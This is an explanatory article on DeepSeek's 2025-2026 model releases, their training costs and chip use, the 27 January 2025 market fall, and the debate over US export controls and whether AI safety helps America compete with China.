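# The DeepSeek releases of 2025 and the argument that AI safety helps the United States compete with China

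## What did DeepSeek release, and which arguments did it test?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a free, downloadable language model that came close to the best American system of the time in mathematics and programming. A week later US technology shares fell sharply. American politicians, investors and researchers disagreed about what the release meant. Some people who worry about AI safety saw it as a reason to tighten limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Other people saw it as a reason to lift safety rules from American developers, and some officials came to see Chinese models as a security problem in their own right. These disagreements involved an older claim, the safety-as-competitiveness argument, that AI safety and security measures don't slow the country down but help the United States stay ahead of China.

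### The releases

DeepSeek was publishing models well before most Americans had heard of it. Its own dated list includes V2.5 in September 2024 and a trial version of R1 that November (DeepSeek, 2025). The four releases at the centre of the American debate came between December 2024 and August 2025.

| Date | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | A general-purpose model, and the base for R1 |
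| 20 January 2025 | R1 | A reasoning model |
| 28 May 2025 | R1-0528 | An update of R1, for which DeepSeek claimed better test scores and fewer false statements |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | A hybrid that can answer at once or reason first |

V3.1 merged the two product lines. DeepSeek claimed that the model's answers matched those of R1-0528 and came faster (Willison 2025, *DeepSeek 3.1*). V3.2 followed on 1 December 2025. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, which Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, judged "almost on the frontier". DeepSeek (2026) announced a smaller and cheaper model, V4.1-Flash, on 10 September 2026, and The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* covered an update to it on 17 October.

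### What an open-weight reasoning model is

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. V3 and R1 each have 671 billion of them but use only 37 billion for any one piece of text, so running them takes less computation than their size suggests. Leading American developers such as OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change or resell the model. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) also invited users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.

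DeepSeek called this "fully open-source", but *open-weight* is more accurate because the company did not release its training data. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) draws this distinction, which matters to researchers who want to reproduce the model. For governments, it matters more that nobody can recall published weights. A state can block DeepSeek's app, but people can still run the model on servers inside the country. The weights also lack some of DeepSeek's safeguards. The company runs a separate filtering system on its own service, so people who download R1 get only the safeguards trained into the model, unless they add a filter themselves.

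R1 is also a reasoning model, meaning that reinforcement learning has trained it to work through intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took the base version of V3 and gave it problems with answers that a program can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program then marked every attempt, comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running a piece of code against tests. Each attempt received a score relative to its group:

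A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is the reward for that attempt. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, within a limit on how far any single step can move the model.

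DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without worked example solutions. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to check and revise its own steps. Those answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added some example answers and further rounds of training when it trained R1, partly to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

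DeepSeek compared R1 with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME against 79.2% for o1, a difference too small to mean much. It trailed on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%), and by more on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek tested R1 itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China. It conceded that its training data might have included reworded versions of older test questions. The description "on par with o1" was fair for mathematics and competitive programming but generous elsewhere.

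### What the $6 million covered

The $5.576 million figure that alarmed investors came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to fit the US export limits then in force. It multiplied those hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The main training run accounted for nearly all of the total and used 2,048 chips for just under two months.

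The figure is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it excluded earlier research and experiments, and the calculation also leaves out salaries and the purchase of chips. Press accounts often omitted these limits, and some gave the figure for the wrong model. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, reported it as the cost of R1, though he noted that it excluded prior research. R1's additional training took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price, which brings the total to about $5.9 million.

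Whether that is remarkably little depends on the comparison. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that V3 matched or beat, needed 30.84 million chip-hours on the stronger H100, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). V3's final run took roughly a tenth of the computing time of Llama's final run. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, claims that the model cost 3% to 5% of what OpenAI reportedly spent to develop o1, but this comparison is looser because it compares the cost of a final run with a reported development cost. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argued within days that V3's cost was roughly in line with an existing downward trend.

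R1 was much cheaper for customers than o1. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times the $0.55 and $2.19 charged for R1. Sellers can set prices below cost or well above it, so these prices are weak evidence of how efficiently DeepSeek trained its models, though they are better evidence of why people tried them.

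### The market shock of 27 January 2025

R1 drew little notice from investors in its first week. On Sunday 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", comparing it to the Soviet satellite launch of 1957 (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). That weekend, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

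On Monday Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than double the previous one-day record for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq index dropped 3.1%, and Broadcom, Oracle and other data-centre suppliers fell by more than the index. President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries".

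V3's training cost had been public for a month by then, so the fall reflected a sudden change in attention more than new information. It also reflected a narrow fear, that AI companies would need fewer chips. Analysts at the brokerage Cantor disagreed that day and expected the industry to want more computing power. Nusca's newsletter made the same point with the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. Neither side was asking whether China had caught up or whether American safety policy was to blame, but the fall was large enough that people in Washington paid attention to both questions.

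### The safety argument before R1

The claim that safety helps a country compete came in several versions, and R1 bears on each of them differently.

The official version of the argument was based on trust. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary, told a meeting of government AI safety institutes in November 2024: "Safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads to more innovation." She added that it would also spare companies heavier regulation later (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*). Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US AI Safety Institute, the testing unit in Raimondo's department, had presented the same reasoning that June on a slide headed "Our belief" (NIST, 2024). Raimondo's evidence was that industry had backed the institutes, which does not show that safer products win customers. Her prepared text also did not mention China. Her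 claim applies to competition with China only if buyers around the world will prefer American models because they trust them more.

The trust version of the argument predicts that DeepSeek's weak safeguards and censored answers will put off customers with something at stake, such as banks and governments, even if the app is popular with curious users. Wide use by such customers after the flaws became public would be evidence against the argument. If customers stayed away only because the company is Chinese, that would not support it, since safety would have played no part in their choice. The app's climb up the download chart is poor evidence either way, because the app is free to try.

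One version of the argument is that a lead over China lets American developers spend months on testing without being overtaken. Training and running the strongest models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and the United States controls much of the supply. Export controls, which ban the sale of these chips to China or require a license for it, are supposed to keep Chinese developers behind, and good security at American laboratories is supposed to stop them from closing the gap by theft. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the Biden administration's chip controls as intended to maintain the American edge.

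This version of the argument allows for good Chinese models, but it predicts that they will trail American ones and that the gap will grow as American companies install more chips. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have a substantial effect. A Chinese model that overtook the American ones using permitted chips would be strong evidence against the lead version, and so would a gap that shrank from one release to the next. If DeepSeek had trained on smuggled chips, as some suspected, that would show a failure of enforcement and leave the reasoning behind the controls intact. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, lent the controls some support when he said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *Rethinking LLM Advancement*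 quotes him but still concludes that controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models near the frontier.

Two further links in the lead version have little to do with chips. Security can protect a company's weights, but a company that sells access to a model also provides its outputs, which a rival can distil. *7 Implications from the DeepSeek AI Release* (2025), from the centre-left American think tank Third Way, made this point, and OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had taken its intellectual property. The other link is how American developers use the time that a lead gives them. If they use it to release the next model sooner, the lead adds no safety, and nothing DeepSeek does can show how they will use it.

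In the standards version of the argument, testing is a way to lead, because if American testers write the methods that other governments use, American companies compete under standards they already know. When the AI Safety Institute published its strategy in May 2024, Raimondo said in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement that the rules of the road for AI should come from societies that uphold human rights, safety and trust. The international network of safety institutes, which had ten members by that November, put the idea into practice, and the US and British institutes had just published their first joint pre-release test of an advanced model.

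R1 was an early trial of the standards version of the argument, which predicts that other governments would look to American tests when deciding whether to allow DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek would come under pressure to meet the same criteria. The argument would fail if those governments used their own judgement or made no assessment, or if the US government gave up its work on testing. Third Way pointed to a rival mechanism, in which influence comes from use. If developers everywhere build on Chinese open-weight models, those models set the norms in practice, regardless of who writes the test methods.

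The opposing argument is that safety rules slow AI development. Before the 2024 election, Trump promised to undo Biden's executive order on AI safety, which he said "hinders AI Innovation" (quoted in Arab News' *US gathers allies to talk AI safety*). Accelerationists go further, holding that AI should develop as fast as possible and that safety rules mostly do harm. The claim that rules slow development is plausible, since any test that a developer must pass before release takes time, and Raimondo's own speech included the principle that a system should not be released if nobody can certify it as safe. But its supporters have to show that the rules in force actually delayed someone. Kelly, in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, described much of Biden's order as a programme to spur innovation through research money and talent.

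If the speed claim holds for DeepSeek, Chinese developers gained ground because they worked under lighter rules. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, drew that conclusion on the day the market fell. Meyer objected that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for its own AI companies. If Chinese rules were at least as heavy as American ones, R1's success would be evidence against the speed claim, or at least suggest that such rules matter less than chips and skill.

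### Three readings of R1, and a test of their influence

People drew three main conclusions from R1. The first was that the United States should tighten limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, because even a talented laboratory had found chips its main constraint. The second was that it should remove safety rules on American developers, because they could no longer count on a comfortable lead. The third was that it should test Chinese models for security flaws and censorship and restrict their use. The AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, later reported such flaws in DeepSeek's models. The first conclusion draws on the lead version of the safety argument, the second on the speed claim, and the third on both the trust and standards versions.

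Supporters of each reading wanted most of their policies before R1 was released, so a later law or rule that fits a reading is weak evidence of DeepSeek's influence. A stricter judgement depends on whether the decision followed R1, whether the people who made it cited DeepSeek, and whether it was already planned or has a better explanation.

The first question can only rule cases out. The second is easy to pass because politicians cite whatever is in the news, and a missing citation does not prove that R1 had no influence, since officials may prefer not to name a company. The third question therefore matters most, but it is also the hardest to answer because it requires judging what would have happened without R1. If a decision followed R1 and its makers cited DeepSeek, but the plan was older, DeepSeek gave them an argument and perhaps some urgency. A decision that passes the first two questions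 counts as shaped by R1 only if nothing else explains it better.

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the markets reacted. Sacks then cited DeepSeek as proof that Trump had been right to rescind it.

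## Did R1 show that chip export controls had failed?

Sacks drew a lesson from R1 about safety rules, but the model bore more directly on another Biden policy, the limits on chip sales. Washington first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Little more than two years later, a Chinese company had built a model that came close to o1, using the weaker H800 chips that those limits allowed. If the controls were meant to keep Chinese developers well behind, they seemed to have failed.

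### A strong model on weaker chips

Two days after the market fell, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. In its account, American companies could buy as many chips as they liked, so they had little reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers could not, so they worked on training methods that needed fewer chips. Once China could make its own leading chips, it would have both the hardware and the better methods. Brookings said the argument held only if DeepSeek's cost claims proved accurate.

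Atalan, at CSIS, wrote that R1 arrived "contrary to what export controls promised", and noted that three other Chinese laboratories had just announced models that they claimed could match o1. He still expected the controls to hurt Chinese companies, because answering users' questions also takes chips, and he thought a shortage would keep the companies from offering their services worldwide.

There is technical evidence that DeepSeek worked around Washington's limits on the speed of links between chips. *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that the H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but has slower links. Developers split a large model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave chips waiting. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the exchanges to run while the chips were calculating, and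 claimed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that the two overlapped almost completely. In a later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), they credited this joint design of software and hardware with "leveling the playing field for smaller teams".

### Amodei's account of the costs

The best-known reply was Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025. He began with how AI models improve and argued that DeepSeek's releases made the controls more important than they had been a week earlier.

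Scaling laws describe how a model gets smoothly better as its developer spends more on training it. In Amodei's made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and hardware keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of performance. If a new technique makes training twice as efficient, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. According to Amodei, companies rarely keep the savings. They spend the same amount or more to get a better model, which is why he called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

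R1 needed a separate explanation because it had caught up with o1 in a few months. Until 2024, developers mostly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was a new stage, and nobody had spent much on it yet. Raising spending on this stage from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains", so for a short time any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. Amodei guessed that R1 had cost very little once V3 existed, and DeepSeek's own later figure of $294,000 fits that guess. He expected this period to end as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. Patel and colleagues also expected matching a rival's reasoning models to take longer as companies learned to scale the method.

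V3 was therefore the model that Amodei thought should have surprised people, and he asked whether it was cheaper than the existing trend would predict. A 2020 paper by his team had estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 1.68 a year. He guessed that the current figure, with hardware and efficiency gains included, was about 4. He also judged that V3 was about 2x behind the leading American models on the scaling curve, meaning that an American developer content with a model as weak as V3 could have spent half as much. The two factors multiply:

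expected saving = 4 (one year of falling costs) × 2 (a weaker model) = 8

V3 would be exactly on trend if it cost an eighth as much to train as year-old American models. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million, and eight times that is about $45 million. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's comparable model, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 cost a little under a fifth as much, and a model on trend would have cost even less.

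The result depends on Amodei's assumption of a one-year gap. In the same essay, he described V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Over that interval, a fourfold annual fall in cost becomes a 2.2- to 3.2-fold fall, which lowers the expected saving to between 4.5x and 6.3x. V3 would then be on trend if the older model cost $25 million to $35 million, and ahead of the trend if it cost more. With the older rate of 1.68, the threshold is about $19 million. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's cost, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

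A comparison with Meta is less favourable to Amodei. V3's final training run took about a tenth of the computing time of the run for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released only five months earlier. If costs fall fourfold a year, five months would explain a saving of less than 2x. Either Meta trained its model inefficiently, or DeepSeek was well ahead of the trend, or both. Amodei himself credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations".

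His argument does not depend on V3's reported cost being false, and an independent calculation suggests that the cost was plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. This shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other and with known scaling laws. It can't show that they are true because, as Amodei pointed out, outsiders can verify the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

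### One training run and a company's chips

V3's reported cost covered only its final training run, so DeepSeek's whole stock of chips is a better guide to its total spending. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American developers had two to three times as many. V3's final run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of DeepSeek's reported total.

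Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. They put the cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, shares the chips and uses them for trading, so the total overstates what DeepSeek could devote to AI research. DeepSeek has not confirmed any of these figures. Amodei told interviewers that the company had 50,000 H100s and later had to correct himself.

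The mix of DeepSeek's chips matters more to the argument about controls than the total number. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, when Washington tightened the rules, and could still sell the H20 after that. The H100 had been banned from the start, so any that DeepSeek owned must have been contraband, though Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the rules. Amodei argued that the mix showed the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have had only H100s. This is weak support for the controls, because the mixed fleet was good enough to train V3. He had a better defence in the timing, since DeepSeek probably bought its H800s before the 2023 ban. V3 is therefore a test of the looser 2022 rules and is weak evidence about the 2023 ones.

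### Why Amodei wanted tighter controls

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that American companies would have both. If China also got millions of chips, both countries would have such AI, making the world "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time, and they might make this "unipolar" lead last by using AI to build better AI. He argued that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

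He conceded that smuggling happens but thought it could not reach the necessary scale. People can hide $1 billion of trade, but he thought $10 billion would be hard to hide and $100 billion harder still. A million chips might also be difficult to move physically.

Amodei also wanted to ban the H20. Nvidia designed it to be poor at training models, but it runs finished models well, and Patel and colleagues noted that its memory is larger and faster than the H100's. Reasoning models produce long outputs during training as well as in use, so a chip that runs models well also helps to train them. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that DeepSeek could not have used H20s for V3 but might have used them for part of R1's second stage. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented within months.

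In the same interview, Amodei linked chip controls to safety. Opponents of AI legislation claimed that if the United States slowed itself down, China would overtake it, and he called this argument "absolutely correct". He saw controls as a way around the problem. With a two-year lead, which he thought was the longest possible, American developers could spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. This is the lead version of the safety argument, and some safety advocates objected that it would feed a race.

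His steps differ a good deal in how much evidence stood behind them at the time.

| Step | What it rested on in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| More spending on training gives better models | Published measurements |
| Costs fall about 4x a year | Amodei's guess, well above the published 1.68x, which left out hardware |
| V3's final run cost $5.6 million | DeepSeek's own report |
| V3 was about 2x behind | Amodei's judgement from internal and public tests |
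| DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips | An estimate by SemiAnalysis |
| AI beyond human ability will need millions of chips by 2026-2027 | Forecast |
| Smuggling cannot supply them | Forecast |

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The gap in computing power grew, as Amodei had predicted. In January 2025 he estimated that DeepSeek's reported chip fleet was a third to a half the size of Colossus, the data centre of the American company xAI. *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, says that by late 2026 a site in Inner Mongolia where Huawei had installed many of its newest chips had about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the overall American advantage in computing power at roughly 16 to 1.

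The gap between US and Chinese models did not grow. Amodei had placed V3 7 to 10 months behind, and 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described major Chinese advances in July. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is state-run, and a small difference in test scores can represent many months of work, so the estimates in months are more informative. Those estimates may be out of date, since *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

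By Amodei's own numbers, if costs fall fourfold a year, a country with a sixteenth of the computing power should need about two years to reach the same capability. This estimate is crude, because no company puts its country's whole stock of chips into one model, but the observed gap is only about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes much of the difference to "drafting", a term from cycling for riding in the leader's slipstream. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American laboratories have already proven, and use American chips. The essay estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

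The American chips came through channels that Amodei had partly foreseen. Smuggled chips make up about a fifth of China's computing supply, and remote access to chips in other countries accounts for nearly a quarter more, according to figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that one Singapore-based firm, Megaspeed, had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of top Nvidia chips to reach China. That is more than the $1 billion Amodei thought people could hide, though it may be less than the $10 billion he thought they could not hide.

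Remote access to chips had worried him less, because Washington could cut it off immediately. But Washington did nothing about it for nearly two years, and in that time Chinese companies trained models that they still have. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for large chip rentals to Chinese customers, and one SemiAnalysis analyst expected this to end most remote access.

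The most important forecast, that AI will outdo people at almost everything by 2027, still has a year left to come true. The safety plan already looks worse, because American developers led by six or seven months at most, and the six months Amodei hoped to spend on safety would use up nearly all of that. ChinaTalk's essay suggests a partial solution. If following American models saves Chinese laboratories about six months, American companies could hold back new models for six months and the gap might barely change, because their rivals would have nothing new to follow. According to the essay, though, limits on American computing power would probably take away a sizable part of the lead.

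### Did scarcity make Chinese companies better?

Brookings was right that scarcity shaped DeepSeek's engineering, as its work on the H800's slow links shows. But that doesn't establish that scarcity left the company better off. Amodei denied that DeepSeek had been much shorter of chips than its American rivals. If he was right, the controls cannot explain its efficiency. If he was wrong, the shortage probably kept DeepSeek from running some experiments.

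American developers also became more efficient without a chip shortage. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them too, and a method that doubles the output of every chip most benefits whoever has the most chips.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that Chinese laboratories were catching up by being more efficient, and that analysts did not think copying from American models fully explained their progress. But engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that their research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. Their account suggests that scarcity was not a net benefit.

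### China's own chips

A more durable objection is that controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make the controls useless. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the United States is better off if China stays dependent on American technology. In March 2025 CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* accepted that controls could at best slow China's efforts. It reported that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had told Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

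Chinese chipmakers have made progress since. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, and the bank UBS estimates that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028. But market share is a misleading measure of progress because it rises whenever imports fall, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. Increasing production is harder. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted, and only a fifth of the advanced memory that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT produces is usable.

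Beijing might have pursued self-sufficiency even without the controls. Washington approved sales of the H200, a better chip than the H20, but Beijing has in effect blocked imports of it so that Chinese companies buy domestic chips. This casts doubt on the idea that access to Nvidia's chips would have kept China dependent on them. The controls may still have sped up the shift. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of a Chinese research firm called the controls a possible "accelerator" for domestic chips. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reported similar views from Chinese analysts in the state-run Global Times.

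Amodei's answer, given to ChinaTalk, was that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would be over by 2030 at the latest. Someone who shares his forecast about AI can accept that the controls speed up China's independence in chips and still support them. But for anyone who expects powerful AI in the 2040s, the same controls give the United States a few years of advantage at the wrong time and deprive American companies of a large market.

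### Anthropic's interest

Amodei also has a financial interest in the controls, because a rule that leaves DeepSeek short of chips makes it a weaker competitor to Anthropic. He told ChinaTalk that Anthropic's main competitors are companies that release strong models, and DeepSeek had just become one.

This is a reason to discount the parts of his argument that readers have to take on trust, namely Sonnet's cost, the 2x gap and Anthropic's internal tests, but it does not refute the argument. Readers can check the rest, and people outside Anthropic reached the same conclusion. A day after his essay, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). The other side has interests too. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Brookings disclosed that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, although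 all of them except Meta have also invested in Anthropic.

### McGuire's reading of V4

DeepSeek's V4 preview of April 2026 gave both sides new evidence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, CFR fellow Chris McGuire argued that V4 showed the controls were working. DeepSeek's own paper compared V4's reasoning with that of American models about half a year old and conceded that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". McGuire thought this was consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

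His stronger evidence was DeepSeek's admission that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro, the larger version, to most customers. Atalan had predicted this bottleneck fifteen months earlier. The shortage later spread. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July, and in November DeepSeek limited the length of documents that its chatbot would read. American officials also asserted that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after Hopper. DeepSeek had named its chips in the V3 paper but did not name them for V4.

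McGuire helped make the policy he was defending. He coordinated US policy on chips, AI and technology competition with China at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' profile *Chris McGuire*. He has also argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huang was wrong to call China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

The shortage of chips for serving V4 to customers is direct evidence that the controls restrict DeepSeek. It is difficult to explain otherwise, since the company had every commercial reason to sell access to its best model. The seven-month American lead is weaker evidence, because it is no longer than the lead Amodei described in January 2025, despite more than a year of further controls and heavy American spending. McGuire blamed smuggling and distillation for the lack of growth, and claimed that closing the loopholes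 would produce a lead "measured in years, not months". But this reasoning fits almost any result, since a growing gap would count as evidence that the controls work and a steady one as evidence that they leak.

Michael Horowitz, writing alongside McGuire, thought the right measure was which country's models people adopt, not the size of the lead. V4 had an advantage there because it was open-weight and at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. That advantage depends partly on others having chips, since people can run V4 on their own hardware even when DeepSeek cannot.

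McGuire's claim about loopholes will be easier to test in 2027. The November rules closed one of the largest loopholes, and people familiar with DeepSeek's plans told the Wall Street Journal that the company was training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If V5 is released about six months behind the best American models, a US lead measured in years will look unattainable, and Huang will have a better case that China learned to manage without Nvidia because of the controls.

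## Did safety advocates agree on what R1 meant?

Amodei wanted a longer American lead partly for safety. Many people who shared his fear of powerful AI drew other lessons from R1. Platformer's *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek* compared the release to a Rorschach test. People who thought America had to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks) took R1 as a warning to move faster. Safety researchers had long feared that talk of a race would make a catastrophe more likely, and for them R1 was a nightmare.

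### A lead as time for safety work

Amodei told ChinaTalk in early February 2025 that someone who worries about a race might still want to be ahead in it. If the United States and China were level, he said, each would have strong economic and military reasons to press on, and neither would stop without very strong evidence of danger. American companies could pull ahead by moving faster, but that would leave them less time to be careful. He therefore supported export controls, though he added that the plan "may be futile".

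R1 gave Amodei some support. By his count, three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company could too. Anthropic had also tested whether DeepSeek's models would give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said they did worse on this test than basically any other model the company had tested. He did not think current models were dangerous in this way, but expected that models might be in 2025 or 2026.

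Amodei only partly argued that safety helps the United States compete. He thought security helped the country stay ahead, and he wanted American counterintelligence to help laboratories protect their models from theft. Safety work, however, uses up that lead, and Amodei said that staying ahead was "in tension" with being careful. He wanted the United States to compete so that it would have time for safety work, and he did not claim that this work would make it more competitive.

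Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, thought China was now about level with the United States. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) quoted him calling any plan that relied on America staying ahead "fragile". Mowshowitz thought Hendrycks overstated China's progress but agreed that such plans were fragile, especially if they included no way to keep the lead. Amodei did have a plan for keeping it, which was export controls, and Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek* quoted the researchers Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, who wrote that the controls had not had time to take effect. In early 2025 nobody could show whether the lead would last.

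### The race as the danger

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Prize winner, chaired the first International AI Safety Report, published on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its 96 experts. When Bengio presented the report in Paris on 6 February, he said DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety" (The Sun, Malaysia). He had told Clarke (2025), in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, that people were putting their effort into winning the race and too little into avoiding something that "blows up in our face".

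Bengio's argument assumes that safety work takes time and money, and that a company with a close rival will be tempted to skimp on it. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI in late 2024, described a "really bad equilibrium" in which even a laboratory that wants to develop AGI responsibly has to reckon with others that cut corners to catch up, so all of them speed up. Adler published this on the day the market fell. He was writing about the AGI race in general, but *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) set his post beside OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise that same day to bring forward some of the company's releases in response to R1.

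That promise is the best evidence that R1 sped up the race, because it came from a leading developer. It is harder to show that safety suffered. OpenAI released its o3-mini model at the end of January, but even before the market fell, Mowshowitz had expected it within weeks, so R1 can have changed the date only slightly. A few days later OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool built on its stronger o3 model, and at first published nothing about safety tests. It told Transformer that it had run them but would hold back the full report until more customers had access. Bengio and Adler feared this kind of shortcut, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek caused it, and OpenAI might have done the same without a Chinese rival.

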